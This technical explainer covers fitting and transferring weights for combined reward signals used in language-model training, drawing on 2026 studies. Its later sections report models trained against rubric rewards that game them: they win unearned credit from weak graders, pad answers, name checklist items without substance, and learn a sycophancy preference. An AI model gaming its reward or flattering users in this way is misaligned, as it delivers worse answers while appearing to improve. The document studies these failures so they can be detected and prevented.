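People may care about different things on the new prompts. Someone may want a short answer when asking for a recipe but a thorough one when asking about a dispute with a landlord. To detect this, the developer has to collect comparisons on the new prompts and refit the weights. If the graders are as accurate as before and the new weights beat the old ones on held-out pairs, people's priorities have probably changed.

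A signal may also matter on the new prompts but have hardly varied on the labelled ones, so the labels contained almost no information about its weight. The developer can find such signals without collecting more judgments, by measuring how much each signal varies between responses to the same prompt and looking for signals that vary much more on the new prompts than on the labelled ones.

Or the signals may become less accurate. A grader that spots mistakes in recipes may miss mistakes in answers about tenancy law. The developer can test this by comparing the graders' outputs with people's yes-or-no labels for some of the new responses. Refitting can move weight to more reliable signals, but it can't recover information that none of the signals contain.

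Reward models can lose accuracy when they move to a new data set, even one of the same general kind. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones, then tested both on other data sets. In one case, the large model beat the small one by 0.3 points on the training data set but fell 2.6 points behind it on another collection of helpfulness comparisons. The data sets differed in their prompts, response style and instructions to annotators, so part of such a loss may reflect different priorities rather than worse scoring. Yes-or-no labels for each grader help separate the two causes.

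### A weight the labels never determined

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled comparisons about cooking, programming and history. One signal is a grader's probability that the response acknowledges the user's distress. None of the users was distressed, so the grader gives 0 to every response. The signal is therefore the same for both responses in every pair, so only the penalty affects its weight, and an ordinary penalty sets that weight to zero.

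The developer then uses the weights on prompts about self-harm. One response lists crisis services thoroughly but coldly, while the other acknowledges the user's distress and gives slightly less information. The fitted weight on practical information is 2 (the numbers are invented).

| Response | Practical information | Acknowledges distress | Total at distress weight 0 | Total at distress weight 2 |
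|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but cold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Kind, slightly less complete | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

With a weight of zero, training would push the model towards the cold response. Any weight above 0.5 reverses the order. The penalty described earlier, which pulls all the weights towards a common value, would give the distress signal a weight similar to the others. That is a better guess here, but a few dozen comparisons on self-harm prompts would be much better evidence.

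The resampling check from the section on overfitting does not detect this problem. Every refit also sets the weight to zero, so the weight looks stable.

Standardising can make the problem worse when the signal varied only slightly on the labelled prompts. Suppose the grader's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.01 on those prompts, and chance gave the signal a standardised weight of 0.02. Dividing this small weight by 0.01 gives a raw weight of 2. On the self-harm prompts, where the two responses differ by 0.8, the signal would then shift the gap by 1.6 points, and chance could just as easily have made the weight negative. The developer should set a minimum for the standard deviation, or leave such signals out of the fit and choose their weights by hand.

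### When an error in the weights matters

Both the never-varying signal and a change in priorities fit one formula. Let e be the fitted weights minus the weights that would be right on the new prompts, and let x be the difference in signals between two responses. The mistake in the predicted reward gap is e·x, and its average square over the new pairs is

eᵀΣe

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over those pairs. An error in the weights does harm only if the signals vary in the direction of the error. (If the signals have become less accurate, some error remains even with the best possible weights.)

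Suppose that the more accurate response to the labelled prompts was nearly always the longer one, and that the fit put 0.5 too much weight on accuracy and 0.5 too little on length. The table gives the typical error in the reward gap between two responses when their differences in accuracy and length each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation between accuracy and length | Typical mistake |
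|---|---|
| 0.95, as on the labelled prompts | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 |

The same weights lead to mistakes more than four times as large once accuracy and length become unrelated. This problem did not show up in the labelled pairs because the two errors nearly cancelled there. Comparing only each signal's spread would not reveal the change in correlation, so the developer should also compare the correlations between signals on the old and new prompts.

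### EcomWriteBench

The best evidence on how well fitted weights transfer comes from online shopping. In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 69 writing tasks at the retailer JD.com, such as product descriptions, customer-service replies and delivery messages. They sorted the tasks into 13 categories and defined 37 abilities, including staying within a length limit, supporting claims with the input, and showing empathy. About 15 abilities apply to a typical task. Three language models graded each response on each ability from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Code checked a few abilities, such as producing valid JSON.

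People who work in retail compared pairs of responses. The main analysis uses the 18,780 pairs on which every annotator preferred the same response. The researchers fitted non-negative weights with a squared hinge loss, which penalises large shortfalls more heavily than the hinge loss that OpenAI used. They fitted one set of weights for all tasks together, one for each category and one for each task.

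For tasks with labels, they tested the weights by holding out a fifth of the queries at a time. For unseen tasks, they left out all of a task's comparisons, fitted the weights to other tasks, and applied them to the omitted task. For the last column of the table, they fitted the weights to the unanimous pairs and tested them on a broader set of 39,321 pairs, which includes those with only majority agreement.

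| Weights | Tasks with labels | Unseen tasks | Tasks with labels, majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: graders give one overall score | 78.5% | not tested | 69.2% |
| Equal | 82.5% | 82.6% | 72.7% |
| One set for all tasks | 85.2% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| One set per category | 87.1% | 84.8% | 76.3% |
| One set per task | 89.0% | not applicable | 77.3% |

On unseen tasks, the shared weights beat equal weights by 2.05 points, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 2.95. That is most of the 2.6 points they gained on tasks with labels, but only about a third of the 6.4 points gained by weights fitted to each task. So the shared weights transfer, but much of the benefit of fitting came from labels on the task itself.

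Category weights are almost two points better than the shared weights on tasks with labels, but only 0.2 points better on unseen tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. A category has about five tasks on average, so in the test on labelled tasks, roughly a fifth of the data used to fit each category's weights came from the task being tested. Much of the apparent benefit of sorting tasks into categories may have come from this overlap.

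The fitted weights differ widely between categories. Format-related abilities get 42% of the weight for food-delivery recommendations, which appear in a fixed layout. Content gets 42% for customer service, and style gets 56% for reminders to buy something again. When the researchers resampled the queries and refitted the weights, the same family of abilities had the largest weight in 98%, 96% and 84% of the refits, respectively. For user reviews, a category with one task, the figure was only 51%.

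Transfer probably looks easier in this study than it would be elsewhere. The unseen tasks are still shopping tasks, with the same graders and the same kind of annotators. The researchers also wrote the list of abilities after examining all 69 tasks, so the signals already suited the task they left out, and only the weights were fitted without it.

Two details may also exaggerate the benefit of fitting. Liang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using the same comparisons they used to report results, though nearby settings gave similar accuracy. They also count ties as errors, and sums of whole-number scores tie more often under equal weights than under fitted ones.

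Better signals helped about as much as better weights. With one grader, equal weights matched 73% to 75% of the judgments and task-specific weights matched 81% to 83%. Averaging three graders raised the match under equal weights to 82.5% without any fitting, although fewer ties may account for some of the gain.

### Partial pooling

A developer with many kinds of prompts could fit one set of weights to everything, which ignores real differences, or a separate set for each kind, which leaves few labels for each fit. Partial pooling is a compromise. Each kind of prompt gets its own weights, but a penalty pulls them towards a shared set. For task k, Liang and colleagues minimise

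(sum of the losses on task k's comparisons) + μ × (squared distance between the task's weights and its category's weights)

The method first fits the shared weights to all the data. It then fits each category's weights with a penalty that pulls them towards the shared weights, and finally fits each task's weights with a similar penalty, of strength μ, that pulls them towards its category's weights. A very large μ gives every task its category's weights, while μ = 0 fits each task separately.

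A weight moves further from the shared value when the task's labels contain more information about it, as with the penalties in the section on overfitting. If none of the comparisons are informative about the weight, it stays at the shared value.

That default is useful because undetermined weights are common. *EcomWriteBench* has 1,069 combinations of a task and an applicable ability. In 81 of them, no labelled pair differed by more than half a point on the ability, and in about a tenth of them, at most two pairs did. But every ability varied somewhere in the full collection, so the shared fit had some information about each one.

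Liang and colleagues also repeated the fits with fewer labels. The percentages are agreement with people on held-out queries.

| Labelled pairs per task | One shared set | Separate fit for each task | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83.5% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| 21 | 84.5% | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| 52 | 85.1% | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| 105 | 85.1% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| All, about 220 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 89.0% |

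With 11 pairs per task, separate fits were less accurate than equal weights, which reached 82.5%. Separate fits needed more than 50 pairs per task to beat the shared set of weights. Partial pooling was the most accurate at every size, but as the number of labels increased, its lead over separate fits fell from 5.6 points to 0.4, and the best penalty strength, μ, fell from 3 to 0.03.

OpenAI fitted the weights of its rule-based rewards separately for each response type, without pooling, which was reasonable because machine-written comparisons were plentiful. Pulling some of those weights toward each other would also have been wrong, because a proposition required in one type of response can be undesired in another.

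### Weights without any labels

A new kind of prompt may have no labels. In Yang and colleagues' importance-aware criteria weighting, a language model compares criteria two at a time. This method can still be used without labels because it needs only the prompt and the list of criteria.

The method records each answer as a ratio, such as 3 if one criterion is more important and 1 if they tie. These ratios form a matrix, and the weights are its principal eigenvector, which approximately reproduces the ratios. Suppose the model judges correctness more important than completeness, completeness more important than tone, and correctness more important than tone. With a ratio of 3 for each comparison, the weights are about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. If the model instead judges tone more important than correctness, its answers are circular and all three weights are equal. The method measures such contradictions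 and, if they are too large, has the model compare every pair again after showing it its earlier reasons.

The table compares this method with equal weights and with Shen and colleagues' correction for overlapping criteria, which also needs no labels. All three use the same criteria and the same grader's verdicts.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Overlap correction | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
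| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

The gains over equal weights average 2.6 points, of which 1.7 come from correcting for overlap without considering importance. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the tolerance for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results slightly, but accuracy changed little for any ratio of 2 or more. With other graders, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.6.

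Models trained with these weights also did better than models trained with equal weights. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.5% on one benchmark, compared with 19.1% for equal weights. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models, so its judgments may have been biased towards responses that fit the weights it set.

Yang and colleagues' average gain is similar to the 2 points from shared weights on unseen shopping tasks, and well below the 6.4 points from using a task's own labels. However, they did not test weights fitted to human judgments, and the data, criteria and graders also differ.

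The experiment by Fan and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it includes yes-or-no scores, which Yang and colleagues' method also uses. On these scores, learned weights improved results more than official importance weights did with both graders, because labels also provide information about which criteria a grader judges badly.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives another reason for modest expectations. It kept the criteria and the grader's verdicts fixed, and started from importance ratings that the model that wrote the criteria had assigned on a scale of 1 to 5. Neither arranging the criteria in a hierarchy nor applying the overlap correction consistently improved results.

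Label-free weights are most useful when every prompt has its own criteria, because no regression can learn a weight for a criterion that appears only once. But ten criteria then require 90 questions per prompt, even before any are repeated. Yang and colleagues also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in specialised fields such as healthcare. For a fixed list of signals, a developer could combine the two methods by asking for importance judgments once per kind of prompt and pulling the fitted weights towards the resulting weights instead of towards equal weights. Yang and colleagues did not try this.

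### Changing the grader or the reward model

A new grader can make the fitted weights wrong even if the prompts stay the same. If it doubles the score gap between responses that meet a criterion and those that don't, the signal counts twice as much at the same weight. Likewise, if a reward model's weight is fixed at 1 and a new version's scores are spread twice as widely, every rule signal counts half as much relative to it.

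In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as graders of research proposals. The new Qwen mostly gave higher scores throughout. The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, which changed the ranking of many proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% had not been in the old version's top 30%. The effect of these changes on a combined reward depends on how they alter the score differences between responses.

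| Change in the grader | Effect on the total reward | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise or fall equally | None on rankings, because the change cancels | Nothing, unless a threshold or a product uses the score |
| Scores spread out or bunch together | The signal counts more or less | Rescale its weight |
| Responses change places | The signal measures something different | Refit all the weights |
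| Nearly all scores are the same | The signal adds nothing | Reword the question or keep the old grader |

Converting the new scores back to the old scale is not enough when the ranking of responses changes. For Qwen and Gemma, the best linear conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals. But a failed grader may still be usable if the question is changed. The new Mistral listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, though it gave both the same score, and rewording the request restored part of the spread in its scores.

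A newer or larger grader is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 graders from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that, between adjacent sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a reliable gain. In AutoMetrics' test on travel plans, the same labels produced a useful combined score with only one of the two graders.

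Refitting after a change of grader needs no new human judgments if the developer has kept the labelled responses, because people's preferences between those responses don't depend on the grader. The developer runs the new grader on the responses, recalculates the signals and repeats the fit. With 300 comparisons and ten graded signals, this takes about 6,000 grader calls. The yes-or-no labels used to check the old grader can also be used to check the new one.

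A hosted model can also change without the developer choosing to replace it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by as much as 13% of the scale. It recommends keeping the version fixed where possible and regularly regrading the same set of essays. Regrading only 20 essays caught four of five shifts. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 grader calls on a varied set of examples before switching, and found that fewer than about 24 examples was not enough.

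### A test for a new domain

The following procedure tests the old weights on a new kind of prompt and helps to identify the cause if they fail.

1. Calculate the signals for several responses to each of a few hundred new prompts, and compare their spread and correlations within a prompt with those in the labelled set.
2. Have people answer the graders' yes-or-no questions for about 50 of the new responses, including some to which each grader said "yes" and some to which it said "no".
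3. Ask people who know the domain to compare 100 random pairs of responses, one per prompt.
4. Measure how often the old weights, equal weights and a refit match those 100 judgments. The refit should use a penalty that pulls it towards the old weights, and cross-validation to measure its accuracy.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights do as well as before, and the refit is no better | The weights transfer | Keep them |
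| The refit wins by changing the weight on a signal that used to hardly vary | The old labels did not determine that weight | Label more pairs that differ on that signal |
| The refit wins, but the graders are accurate and the signals varied before | People's priorities differ | Use separate weights, pulled towards the old ones |
| All three do badly and the graders make many mistakes | The signals are less accurate here | Improve the graders, then refit |
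| All three do badly but the graders are accurate | A signal is missing, or people disagree | Ask people for their reasons and repeat some pairs |

With 100 comparisons, only large differences will be clear. To choose between the old weights and equal weights, the developer can have people judge another 100 pairs that the two sets of weights rank differently. If the two sets disagree on 20% of all pairs and the old weights are four percentage points more accurate overall, the old weights have about a 97% chance of agreeing with the human judgments on most of the 100.

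The new comparisons can then be added to the fitting data, and partial pooling will use them even if there are too few for a separate fit.

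## Training a model against the fitted reward

A fitted reward that agrees with held-out judgments correctly ranks responses similar to the labelled ones, but this does not make it safe to train against, because training changes the responses. Training samples many responses and reinforces those that score higher, so after a few hundred steps the model may write text unlike anything the labellers read. The score can then keep rising while the real quality of the text stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

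Suppose people like longer responses up to about 500 words and dislike extra length beyond that, but all the labelled responses have between 200 and 400 words. The regression would then give length a positive weight, say 0.4 per hundred words.

| Length in words | Fitted reward | Real value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 600 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

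The fitted reward correctly ranks every pair between 200 and 400 words, so a held-out test would show no errors. Training against it would still push the model towards 1,000 words.

Small errors in the weights can also matter more once a model is trained against the reward. Suppose people don't care about headings, but the fit happened to give them a weight of 0.1, next to 0.6 for accuracy. If the two signals are unrelated and vary equally, these weights still rank about 95% of ordinary pairs as the right ones would. But a model can add headings more easily than it can become more accurate. If training raises accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations and headings by 8, the reward rises by 0.3 for accuracy and 0.8 for headings, so almost three-quarters of the increase comes from something people don't care about.

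### Compositional preference models

A combined reward has only a few weights, so it should contain fewer accidental errors for a model to exploit than a neural network with billions of parameters. Go and colleagues tested this in 2023 with compositional preference models. A language model scored each response on 13 qualities, such as factuality and readability, and the researchers added length, which gave them 14 weights to fit.

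The researchers fitted the weights separately on two sets of 10,000 comparisons and trained an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters on each set. They then used best-of-n selection, which means generating n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. For each method, they used the version from the first set to choose among up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and measured how much the second version's score for the chosen response differed from the first's. The scores stayed much closer together for the two weighted sums than for the two ordinary reward models.

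That result concerns errors that come from the choice of labelled examples. Two fits that use the same 14 signals share any faults in those signals, so they can agree closely on a response that both overrate. Go and colleagues came closer to measuring this overrating in a second experiment, where they took all the training labels from another reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. As the number of candidates grew, the gap between the fitted score and the stand-in's score appeared later and stayed smaller for the weighted sums than for the ordinary reward models.

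Neither experiment shows that weights fitted to a small gold set remain reliable when a model is trained against them. Ten thousand comparisons, about 700 per weight, is not a small set. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000, pairs of fits became consistent at around 500, which is encouraging, but consistent fits can still be wrong. Best-of-256 selection also puts much less optimization pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning does. It can only choose a response that the original model already writes fairly often, whereas training can reach very unusual responses through many small changes.

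### How models exploit graded criteria

Several experiments in 2026 trained models against long checklists of graded criteria. People or language models had assigned the weights rather than fitting them to human comparisons. The experiments therefore show how weighted sums fail under training, but not whether fitted weights would have failed less.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's errors from gaps in the criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, and had three leading models check the grader's marks. At each checkpoint, they calculated what share of the credit all three checkers rejected, counting only criteria on which the model had newly started to earn credit.

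| Grader used in training | Rejected share, medical | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the model was mostly learning to get credit it had not earned. About a third of all false credits went to responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving.

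Graders can give credit for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that met it, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem, which a better grader doesn't solve. The three checkers preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader on 86% of prompts when they compared responses using the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged the same responses without them. After training, completeness was 1.1 points higher on a 7-point scale, but factual correctness was 0.9 points lower, relevance 1.1 lower and conciseness 2.9 lower. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried about 90% of the total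 weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried under 9%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical checklists. Coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care not be buried in other text.

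Weights fitted to comparisons of whole responses might do better here, because people can reject a bloated answer whatever the checklist contains. But the weights can only reflect that judgment if one of the signals measures bloat and some of the labelled responses are too long.

### What the training algorithm does to the weights

Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm converts each response's total reward into an advantage:

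advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so the advantage stays the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout* that any other divisor shared by the whole group, such as the total weight of the criteria, also cancels. Multiplying OpenAI's hand-set weights by ten did change the trained model, because the helpfulness reward model's weight stayed at 1. The overall scale still matters in methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. If the algorithm maximizes the raw reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, doubling the weights halves the penalty's relative effect.

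Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the scale of the differences between fitted rewards. In a group of two, a fitted gap of 0.1 and one of 3 both give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so a near coin toss affects training as much as a clear preference. A developer can leave out groups whose rewards barely differ. Removing the division is riskier. When *GDPO* tried this while training a model to call software tools, the model never learned the required output format.

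A related loss of information occurs with several signals, and *GDPO* standardises each one separately to avoid it. Its example has two responses and two yes-or-no signals, and the first response meets neither requirement.

| The second response meets | Advantages, total standardised | Advantages, each signal standardised |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both requirements | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

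Standardising each reward separately gives more credit for meeting both requirements than for meeting only one, as it should. On the tool-calling task, this raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of its responses in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%.

Giving every signal the same spread within a group can distort the effect of the fitted weights. As the section on fitting showed, it can magnify a trivial difference between graded scores. It also changes how much yes-or-no signals count. In a group of eight responses, meeting a requirement that only one response meets counts about 1.5 times as much as meeting one that four meet, even if the fitted weights are equal.

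Even when the algorithm preserves the ratios between weights, the trained model may not reflect them. *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right. The model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of hard problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. The ratio between two fitted weights describes how people trade one quality against another, but how much of each quality the trained model has also depends on how hard that quality is to improve.

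### Changing the weights during training

If the model quickly masters the easy criteria and keeps failing the hard ones, a developer could move weight to the hard ones as training proceeds. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric does this between stages of training. It sorts criteria into groups by importance, from nice-to-have to must-have, with a separate class for dangerous content. It also distinguishes criteria that change when one fact in the prompt changes. The weight of a criterion in group g is

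w = ω × exp(τ)

where ω is the starting weight for its level of importance and τ is an adjustment shared by the group. After each stage, the method measures how often the model fails each group's criteria and updates

τ ← τ + η × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate)

Suppose the step size η is 0.5, and the model fails one group's criteria 60% of the time when the average failure rate is 40%. Then τ rises by 0.1 and the group's weights rise by about 10%. Limits keep these changes from overturning the original priorities. If the starting weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, an adjustment can at most double or halve a weight, and a less important group can't overtake a more important one.

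MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and checks that a response contains evidence for each credit it receives. With the criteria and weights fixed but the other parts unchanged, scores were 3.2 points lower on HealthBench's hard subset and 4.4 points lower on a test with dental X-rays. These differences combine the effects of rewriting and reweighting, and they come from one training run per setting.

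The final weights and wording worked less well than the original rubric when used from the start of training. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on them, and it scored 9.0 on the hard medical questions, while ordinary training with the original rubric held fixed reached 10.6. The untrained model scored 8.8, and the full method reached 13.0. Weights adapted in this way reflect what one model was getting wrong at one time, which is different from what people value. A developer who has fitted weights to human judgments can start from those weights, allow only small adjustments, and keep the original fit for measuring progress.

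### Overruling biased judgments

Sometimes the fit succeeds but the developer doesn't want to train on the result. *From Constitutions to Control*, which fitted weights to language models' own rankings, gives an example. It converted Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. It used 89 of them, mostly those whose scores varied enough in the experiments, and about 800 rankings from each of three open models.

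The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution tells Claude to avoid sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned to favor sycophancy without anybody noticing, but here the researchers could see the positive weight and replace it with a penalty. They then tested whether a trained model rated the same poem or proof more highly when the user claimed to like it. A stronger penalty reduced the difference in ratings for all three models, including on written arguments, which were not in the training data.

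The researchers also changed other weights where there was no bias to correct. Moving weight between the criteria for conservative and liberal arguments shifted the models' political lean, even on topics left out of training. Raising the weights on four helpfulness criteria made the models both more helpful and more harmful. The political change had little effect on helpfulness or harmfulness, and the helpfulness change had little effect on political lean. However, the training was mild. For each prompt, the researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, so the model had no chance to search for new ways of raising its score.

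A developer who changes a fitted weight needs a better reason than disliking the result, or there is little point in collecting judgments. One good reason is that the labellers' choices depend on something they would not defend. To test for this in the case of sycophancy, the developer can ask people to compare two reviews of a poem without telling them what the poem's author thinks of it. If the preference for the flattering review disappears, the fitted weight was measuring how much the labellers enjoyed agreement. Another reason is that the labellers couldn't judge the quality being measured, for example if they preferred confident answers whose errors only a specialist would notice. A third is that the preferred responses harm someone else, for example by helping the user hurt another person.

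There is no such test for political lean. Changing the weights in the same way can shift a model's lean equally well in either direction, and no experiment on the labellers can show which direction is right.

When there is a good reason, the developer can constrain the weight's sign and refit, which lets the other weights adjust. But a correlated signal such as warmth may then gain weight and stand in for the constrained one. Editing the weight after the fit, as suggested earlier for headings and length, avoids this. Agreement with the original held-out judgments will probably fall because they contain the same bias, so the right test is agreement with the comparisons without the misleading information.

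Leaving a signal out of the reward can also keep a model from learning a bias. The same researchers altered preferences about job recommendations so that up to 100% of them matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them. The weighted sums hardly did, because none of their criteria recorded which gender a recommendation favoured. One criterion measured whether changing a person's gender changed the answer, but it could not represent a preference for stereotypes over their opposite. A bias could still enter through any signal correlated with it.

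### When a sum is the wrong formula

When a reward simply adds up the scores for each criterion, a response can make up for missed criteria by meeting easy ones. OpenAI's class signals reduce this weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether this weakness caused the collapse in appropriateness. Every row of the table uses the same criteria except the row with rewritten groups.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
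|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The adjusted weights tripled the importance of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless medical tests, but they made no difference. They were set by hand, so weights fitted to physicians' choices might have done better, but a response could still earn points for every easy item it mentioned.

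Grouping reduces the reward for meeting an easy criterion. Suppose a group contains three criteria, and the model meets each of the other two 30% of the time. If these are independent, meeting the third criterion completes the group only 9% of the time, so it adds little reward until the model improves on the others. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, because giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3). In all the successful versions, no criterion gets separate credit. None of them came near the untrained model's appropriateness. The reward also still adds up across groups, so the model could gain by writing more.

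OpenAI took the idea further in the safety training used for GPT-5. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is how well the response complies with the safety policy. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The invented scores below are for responses to a request for dangerous instructions.

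| Response | h | s | h × s | h + 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and incomplete | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and complete | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Detailed and borderline | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 3.4 |

The sum and the product differ most when every response in a group is unsafe. The sum gives a complete set of dangerous instructions more reward than an incomplete one, whatever the weight on safety, so training would make the model more useful to an attacker. The product gives both zero reward, so training favors neither.

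The product scores the borderline answer slightly above the helpful refusal, which the sum does not, and it barely separates a curt refusal from an unsafe answer. The first problem is easy to fix by adding exponents. The logarithm of the reward hᵃ × sᵇ is a log h + b log s, so the regression described earlier can fit a and b to human comparisons. With a = 1 and b = 2, the borderline answer falls to about 0.23 and the helpful refusal stays at 0.40. Since zero has no logarithm, the developer has to replace zeros with a small number such as 0.01 for the fit, and should restore them for training.

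In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the new training produced safer responses to ambiguous requests than training on refusals did, and about equally safe responses to clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. But the new training also changed the example responses the model first learned from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards.

A third option is to give credit for one signal only if another is high enough. Verma arrived at this option after the failed search project described at the start. *GDPO* tested it by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With the rewards standardised separately in both cases, this condition raised accuracy on the hard maths problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Once short, wrong answers no longer earned the length reward, lowering its weight had a steady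 effect on length, as intended.

A developer with a small gold set can sensibly write the essential requirements into the formula and fit weights to everything else. A few hundred comparisons will contain few serious failures, so the developer can't use them to estimate how much accuracy or friendliness should make up for one. In most cases no amount should, and the developer can decide that without a regression.

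### Checks before and during training

A developer can find some loopholes before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, so the 7.3-point gain was far larger than the noise. The same test on a fitted reward takes an afternoon. The developer can add headings, padding, praise and disclaimers to ordinary responses, delete important content from others, and see which edits raise the total.

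During training, the developer should record the average of every signal as well as the total reward. Multiplying the change in each average by the signal's weight gives that signal's contribution to the increase in reward. In the example at the start of this section, headings would account for almost three-quarters of the increase. An average that has moved outside the range of the labelled responses is another warning, since none of the judgments apply there.

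The total reward alone does not show when training has started to go wrong. Yang and colleagues scored their models every 20 steps with the grader used in training and with a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, after which the stronger grader's score fell while the training grader's kept rising. A widening gap between the two scores is the sign to look for, because a grader that is always too generous would produce a constant gap.

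The paper's own remedy is to leave out a random part of the checklist at each step, so that no single criterion earns credit every time. The table shows the stronger grader's scores for the largest model.

| | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checklist | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

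Leaving criteria out slowed the decline, but stopping training at the right time helped more. The ordinary science model's best checkpoint scored ten points higher than the late average of the model trained with criteria left out. Picking the best of many checkpoints accounts for only a small part of this gap.

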